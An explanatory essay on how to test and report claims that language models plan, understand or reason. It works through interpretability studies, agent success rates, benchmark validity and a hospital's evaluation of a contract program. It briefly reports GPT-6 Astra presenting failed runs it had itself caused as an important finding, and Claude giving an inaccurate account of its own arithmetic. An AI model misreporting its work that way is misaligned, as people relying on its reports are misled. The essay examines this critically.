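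Some models still produce fewer valid plans when familiar names are replaced. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms in Blocksworld problems without changing the problems themselves. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with no renaming to 40 per cent with every term renamed. The model was evidently relying on what the words meant, which a conventional planner never does. It may still have been planning, since a cook would also make more mistakes if random strings replaced "flour" and "whisk" in her recipe.

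A valid plan reveals little about how a model produced it. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Anyone who follows this rule can write a valid plan hundreds of steps long without thinking more than one step ahead. So saying that a model produced a valid plan is compatible with saying that it writes token by token, and doesn't imply that it looked ahead.

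### Looking ahead to a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, also studied how it writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for words that rhyme with it, and these had activated the two candidates. The researchers had expected to find that the model improvised the line, choosing each word to fit the ones before it and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

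The researchers then changed the model's internal state at the line break. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem, the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but didn't rhyme.

The changes also affected the words before the ending. In the original line, the features for "rabbit" made the word "like" more probable, because a comparison was a good way to introduce a rabbit. When those features were suppressed, the model chose a transition that suited "habit". In a poem about moonlight, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The mention of a meadow suggests that the model does not wait until it reaches the ending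 to choose it.

The researchers changed the features for "rabbit" without changing the first line, which showed that the features influenced the second line. Finding only that the features were active would have been much weaker evidence. The first line mentions a carrot, and a network might represent rabbits whenever a text mentions carrots, without using that information to write the next line.

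An intervention can also mislead, because forcing a feature to be strongly active can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. A strong enough push towards "green" might make the model write the word anywhere. Two results count against this explanation. The same change had no effect on the ending when the researchers made it at tokens other than the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also removed something the model had produced without their help, so that result doesn't depend on an artificial plan.

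The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude always plans its rhymes. In the other poems, they couldn't tell whether the model had improvised or their tools had missed the plan. When they activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. A later study, *What's the Plan?*, used simpler methods and found signs of the same kind of planning in many models, in rhymes and in answers to questions.

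The everyday claim that the model "had the rhyme in mind before it began the line" is consistent with the model producing one token at a time. It would conflict with a more detailed scientific description, on which nothing inside the model represented the line's ending until it reached the last word. A record of the network's internal states, unlike the college auditor's accounts, can show whether this everyday claim is true.

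Choosing a rhyme seven words ahead involves less than planning a journey, and the experiment doesn't show that Claude weighed "rabbit" against "habit". A critic may object that this is too modest to count as planning. But people also say that a poet planned a rhyme when it simply came to her before the rest of the line. If the critic reserves "plan" for deliberate choices over longer periods, the dispute is about what the word means, which the experiment can't settle.

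### Pursuing a goal for several hours

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes. Each result is added to the text that the model reads before it writes the next command. The goal and the remaining steps can stay in that text or in a file. An agent can therefore follow a plan for hours even if nothing inside the model represents more than the next few words, just as a forgetful person can follow a plan by writing it down.

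OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35 per cent of those that involved launching it, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. These differences don't directly measure how well agents plan. An agent monitoring a training run may only need to notice when a number looks wrong, and an agent writing code may fail because of one bad line even if its plan was good.

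The rise since March is also hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents.

Working alone matters most when judging whether an agent pursued a goal, because a researcher who steps in whenever the agent gets stuck does some of the planning. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. It is hard to see how they could have finished several hours' work on so many tasks without ever responding to an error or an unexpected result, though OpenAI's success rates don't record how often the agents revised their plans.

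People still make most of the larger plans. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning in the first eight months of the year. That could be because researchers seldom asked them to, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people have to correct. It would therefore be fair to say that an agent planned how to carry out an experiment that a researcher had chosen.

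None of this conflicts with the fact that the model inside the agent produces one token at a time. But a description of what the agent receives can conflict with the everyday claim. If the agent never receives information that a booking failed, it can't have changed its plan in response. If the software drops the user's goal from the text after an hour and the agent has no other record of it, the agent can't still be pursuing that goal, even if it appears to be.

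### What would show that a model did not plan

One invalid timetable shows only that the model failed once. To show that it can't produce valid plans of a certain kind, a critic needs failures on many new problems that the model had enough space to solve. GPT-3.5's score of zero out of 360 is strong evidence of this sort, but only for problems of that difficulty. The critic should also check that the model still fails when the problems use ordinary names, because a model that fails only when random strings replace the names may be able to plan a real delivery.

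Showing that a model did not look ahead is harder. Researchers may fail to find a planned word because their tools missed it. Better evidence would be a trace of the whole calculation in which the last word depended only on steps that the network took after writing the rest of the line. An experimenter could also use the text alone, by collecting many opening lines on the same subject that call for different rhymes and comparing the words in the middle of the lines that the model writes next. If the required rhyme made no difference to those words, the model was probably not writing towards it.

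The obvious way to test whether an agent plans is to change something halfway through its task. In one PlanBench test, the hand unexpectedly drops its block onto another stack and the model has to make a new plan. GPT-4 succeeded 48.1 per cent of the time. The forced detours that one of the taxi models failed to handle were a similar test. If a travel agent program keeps trying to book the 7.30 after reading that the operator has cancelled it, "it is following a list of steps" describes it better than "it is planning how to get her to Leeds".

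## How to test and report claims about understanding, reasoning and planning

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a program that uses a language model to answer staff questions about supplier contracts. The vendor writes in its brochure, "This model understands contract law." An evaluator has to find out how far the hospital should believe this and report the answer in words that a busy manager won't misread. A judge may also read the report if a supplier later sues.

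### What each view asks of the evaluator

If the everyday and scientific descriptions answer different questions, as Ryle thought, the evaluator should answer them separately. She shouldn't list "it only predicts tokens" as a fault of the program, or treat a high mark on a law test as an explanation of how the program works.

If people use "understand" in different senses, a report should state which sense it uses. Nguyen goes slightly further, asking researchers to make clear what they are claiming, what they assume and how far their conclusion extends.

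If everyone is disputing the same question, she needs evidence that both sides accept. Before the test, she could ask the seller and the hospital's most sceptical lawyer to agree on which results would change their minds.

If a dispute is about how people should use a word such as "understanding", no test will settle it. The writer should then explain why she chose the word, given what readers are likely to do after reading it.

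The evaluator doesn't have to decide which view is right, because one report can follow all this advice. But naming a sense can also let a seller avoid the question buyers care about, for example by defining "understands contract law" as passing the seller's own test. The evaluator should accept a definition only if it is close to what buyers would take the sentence to mean. Otherwise she should use another word.

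### The five steps

Chen and colleagues offer a five-step procedure for judging whether a system understands a target. The evaluator specifies the system, specifies the target, chooses a notion of understanding, checks that the evidence fits the claim, and only then gives a verdict.

The system could be language models in general, one trained model, that model with access to the hospital's contracts, or the model together with the lawyer who words the questions. A result for one may not hold for another. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and worse in another. Some products also send different questions to different models without telling the user, so the evaluator may be able to test only the product as a whole.

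The wording of the instructions matters too. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses studies in which researchers asked GPT-4 to label comments that appealed to authority. GPT-4 found only about 15 per cent of the comments that people had labelled this way when asked about each moral theme separately, but it applied the label far too often when asked about all the themes at once. The evaluator should therefore test the program with the instructions the hospital will use.

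The target also needs to be narrower than "contract law", which covers everything from a tenancy to the sale of an oil company, under the laws of many countries. A language model that handles a hard part of a subject can't be assumed to handle the easy parts, as a person usually can. Nguyen notes that models which solve research problems in mathematics have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. So a good answer about the sale of an oil company doesn't show that the program can read an order for surgical gloves.

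The third step is to choose between a model-based and an ability-based account of understanding, and to decide whether understanding also requires a certain history or experience. A hospital that wants reliable answers has most reason to care about ability. It might also require a certain internal structure if it expected unusual contracts that no test could cover.

At the fourth step, the evaluator compares the evidence with the claim. If all her questions concerned supply contracts, she can test other kinds of contract or narrow the claim to supply contracts. She may also have to respecify the system so that the claim matches the evidence. The fifth step, the verdict, is short once she has done this work.

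### What a bar exam shows

The fourth step also requires the evaluator to say whether good performance is itself understanding or only evidence of it. In an election, getting the most votes is winning, whereas a lead in the polls is only evidence that a candidate will win. The lead means little if the pollsters asked the wrong people, an objection that doesn't apply to the votes.

Examiners usually treat a law student's mark in the bar exam as evidence of how well the student would handle problems that weren't on the exam. It is good evidence because students who do well can normally handle those problems too. That may not be true of GPT-4, despite its high mark. Chen and colleagues warn that people may trust a system too much if they apply to it the assumptions that make exams informative about people.

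Suppose an engineer discovers that a model had memorised most of a law exam. Its score is then much weaker evidence of legal understanding, because memory explains the result, but anyone who thinks the score constitutes understanding has no reason to change their verdict. If researchers report the score without explaining how it bears on understanding, readers can't tell what the discovery changes.

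Few people would equate understanding the law with a score on one exam. On a more plausible ability-based account, it is the ability to answer a much larger range of questions, including many that nobody has asked. The exam score is then evidence of that wider ability, just as it is evidence of internal structure on a model-based account. Both accounts therefore require a reason to think that the exam questions are representative of the larger range.

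### How many questions to ask

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, give an ability-based definition that is precise enough to calculate with. They define a subject by a set of questions, the probability that each question comes up, and a rule that gives every answer a score from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

1. Its average score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7.
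2. The probability that it gives an absurd answer, meaning one that scores 0, is below a very small limit, such as 1 in 1,000.

The second condition excludes a program that answers 95 per cent of questions perfectly but gives disastrous answers to the rest, such as telling the hospital to stop paying for its oxygen. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It is a poor answer to "What is one plus one?" but an excellent one to "Does P equal NP?" If the program is asked who pays for a late delivery and the contract doesn't cover this, it should get a high mark for pointing that out.

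Nobody can ask every question about contract law, but a random sample can support a conclusion about the rest. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the number of questions needed to estimate an average score to within a margin *m* with 95 per cent confidence:

*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2*m*²)

For a margin of 0.05, the sample size *n* is 738, whether the subject contains ten thousand questions or ten billion. If the program averages 0.80 on 738 random questions, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its average over the whole subject is between 0.75 and 0.85.

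Testing for absurd answers requires a larger sample because they are rare. If a program gives an absurd answer once in every 1,000 questions on average, the probability that it gives none in *n* questions is 0.999^*n*. For 738 questions, this is about 48 per cent, so a program that fails the second condition could easily look faultless. The probability falls below 5 per cent only at 2,995 questions, so about 3,000 answers with none absurd put the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. To allow for one absurd answer, an evaluator needs about 4,700 questions.

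These figures depend on the evaluator drawing each question independently from the questions the program will face, so three thousand rewordings of 50 questions would not be enough. A random sample may also contain few questions on a topic that matters. If 5 per cent of the hospital's questions concern guarantees, a sample of 738 will include about 37 of them, and the evaluator could estimate the average score on guarantees only to within about 0.22.

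Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimated that having a person mark an answer cost $5 to $50 in 2024. At those prices, marking 3,000 answers would cost $15,000 to $150,000, and the hospital would have to pay again when the seller replaced the model. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking fewer questions by giving credit for explanations. If a program states the exact procedure it used, and that procedure works for a thousand similar questions, the evaluator doesn't need to ask them all.

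This depends on whether the program used the procedure it states and continues to use it. An evaluator can't assume that it did, as Claude's account of carrying the one when it added 36 and 59 shows. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only unambiguous procedures, such as computer code. If the contract program calculates notice periods by running code, the evaluator can read the code and confirm that it produced the answer. She can't confirm how the program got its answer from a paragraph about how carefully it considered the notice clause.

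The definition is more controversial than the sampling. Leyton-Brown and Shoham follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its practical effects. On their definition, Block's enormous table of conversations would count as understanding any subject it discussed well enough. Block would reject the definition, but he could still use the sample to estimate how often the table is right.

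### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't show whether the questions were the right ones. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test can lack it even when the examiners mark consistently.

Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores agreed modestly, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35, but neither predicted well whether the couple exchanged contact details, where the correlation was about 0.12. Both had taken words such as "no" and "not" as signs of rejection, although in these conversations those words weakly predicted attraction. So if the hospital's evaluator saves money by having another language model mark the 3,000 answers, agreement with a lawyer's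 marks isn't enough to show that the model's marks are valid, because both might reward a confident tone.

Pita's remedy is to break what is being measured into parts, ask for evidence in the text for each part, and combine the parts by a stated rule. To mark an answer about whether the hospital can end a contract, the evaluator could check separately whether it identifies the right clause, applies the notice period and notes any exception. Her rule for combining these checks might be to fail any answer that misses an exception, however good the rest is.

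A benchmark can also stop measuring an ability because developers have trained their models for it. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, a public benchmark of professional work, and kept them private. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6 per cent on the public tasks and 62.9 per cent on the private ones. Claude Fable 5's score fell less, from 78.6 to 65.3 per cent, which put it ahead of Opus 5. Both scores could have fallen because the private tasks were harder. The change in ranking is better evidence that the public scores partly reflected familiarity with the benchmark, although the new tasks may have suited Fable 5 better. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are worth having.

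Benchmark tasks also tend to be neater than real work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expected models to become more useful as their scores rose, but thought the tasks were so self-contained that even high scores would not show that a model could do a whole job. In the hospital's case, a question is easier when the relevant clause is attached than when the program has to find the contract.

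Results in law show how much the choice of test can matter. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law. The tasks can run for eight hours and involve searching through large collections of files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, nearly every model scored zero on the legal tasks. Someone could therefore cite bar exam results as evidence that models understand law, or GDPx results as evidence that they don't, without getting any fact wrong.

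The zero is imprecise because the 206 tasks come to only about 19 per field. If a model failed all of 19 randomly chosen legal tasks, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident only that it would pass fewer than about 15 per cent of such tasks. Expert markers also disagree. Under30CEO reports that they agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time on a set of GDPval tasks, which limits what can be inferred from a small difference between two models.

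In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI began publishing audits of benchmarks (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported on eight more. Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not judge the other four because too little information was available. Eight audits can't show what share of all benchmarks are flawed, but they are a good reason to check a benchmark before quoting its results.

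### Leading an index and falling short at work

Epoch also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were at the top. Epoch tested both models and four others on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

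An evaluator could truthfully report either that the two models outperform their rivals on a mixture of benchmarks or that Epoch could not leave its own tasks to either one. The first finding might help a manager who is choosing an assistant and will check its work, but a manager who plans to stop checking would need the second.

The index also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of two slightly older models by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering.

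Scores for real work also need careful interpretation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test from October, in which the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Their work met 65 per cent of the requirements on a list, but these may have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that they had done 65 per cent of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader using a list of requirements might deduct only a few marks for this mistake, although it made the main conclusion worthless. This is why Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition limits absurd answers separately from the average score.

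Epoch's October test had only 11 tasks, so different tasks could change the scores a good deal. Two models near the top of an index may also differ widely on a particular kind of work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many tasks as Fable 5.2 on a legal benchmark. The benchmark requires a model to find facts across several documents, and a single invented citation reduces its score to zero on the main measure. OpenAI published a result that favours its own model, but the result is closer to the hospital's needs than Epoch's graphics and research plans are.

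### Claims about reasoning and planning

If the brochure also says the program "reasons about your obligations" and "plans your renewals", the evaluator has to work out which claim each phrase makes. For each claim, the table gives a test and a sentence she could use if the program passed.

| What the claim might mean | How to test it | What the report could say |
|---|---|---|
| Its written argument is sound. | A lawyer checks every step against the contract. | "The written reasons support the answer." |
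| It reached its answer through that argument. | Change the notice period in the written steps and let the program continue. | "The answer changed when the stated notice period changed." |
| It produces a workable timetable for renewing a contract. | Compare every date with the contract and the hospital's calendar. | "The timetable met every deadline." |
| It pursues the renewal and adjusts to events. | Halfway through, have the supplier reject the proposed date. | "It rescheduled the later steps without help." |

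A program could pass the first test and fail the second. The hospital could still use the program's arguments if a lawyer checked them, but shouldn't treat them as a record of what the program considered.

Tests of planning should include facts the program has to find for itself. On ShellBench, which gives agents emails, calendars and chats, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5 per cent of cases, according to UA.News. A schedule that omits the pickup can look complete to anyone who doesn't know about the child. ShellBench's designers also ran every task three times under identical conditions. Even the best model succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, so an evaluator who runs each task once may report a lucky success as an ability.

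### "This model understands contract law"

To evaluate the brochure's claim, the hospital's evaluator first specifies the system as version 3.1 of the program, with access to the hospital's contracts but not the internet. She specifies the target as questions staff ask about supply contracts under English law. She chooses an ability-based account because the hospital wants to know when it can rely on the answers. She counts an answer as absurd if it cites a clause or case that doesn't exist.

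Suppose she draws 3,000 questions at random from a large archive of real questions about single-document contracts, and lawyers mark the program's answers. The program averages 0.84, with a margin of error of about 0.025, and the lawyers find no invented clause or case. She also changes the notice period in 200 contracts, and the program's answers change correctly in 192 of them. This is evidence that it doesn't merely repeat what such contracts usually say. But when she tests it on 100 contracts that a later letter amended, it misses the amendment in 31.

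The evidence doesn't support "This model understands contract law." It says nothing about employment contracts, and the missed amendments are a serious failure even within supply contracts. The evaluator therefore narrows the target and writes:

"When version 3.1 can search the hospital's contracts, its answers to staff questions about single-document supply contracts under English law get an average mark between 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1. It invents a clause or case in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, but it often misses later amendments. Both figures have 95 per cent confidence and come from 3,000 random questions that lawyers marked in November 2026."

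A follower of Leyton-Brown and Shoham could add that the program understands this narrow subject, since it meets both their conditions, while a follower of Searle could deny it. The hospital can act on the sentence without waiting for them to agree, and a court could use it to judge what the hospital had reason to rely on. If the hospital let the program handle an amended contract unsupervised, it ignored a warning in its own report.

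### The demand for a short verdict

Most people who use the program will not read a sentence that long. A ward manager deciding whether to order more gloves wants a yes or a no. People also remember a claim and forget its qualifications, so careful wording in a report may do little good.

A short verdict can still be accurate if it states what people may do. A driving licence shows which vehicles its holder may drive, not whether she understands driving, and the examiners keep the details of her test. The hospital could similarly put a notice on the program's opening screen: "Use for questions about supply contracts. Ask a lawyer if anyone has amended the contract." This notice is hardly longer than "This model understands contract law", and it puts the most important limitation where staff will see it.

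Some evaluators of AI already report how well systems perform specific tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of freelance projects that a model completes at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index began, and Fable 5 later scored 15.8 per cent. Clients can use these figures without deciding what understanding is, though they can learn little about a particular project from an average over animation, architecture and audio.

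If the seller insists on keeping "understands" in the brochure, the evaluator can ask staff who have read the brochure what they would let the program do with an amended contract. If they would let the program cancel the contract without asking a lawyer, the hospital has a good reason to keep the word off the screen, even if the word is philosophically defensible.
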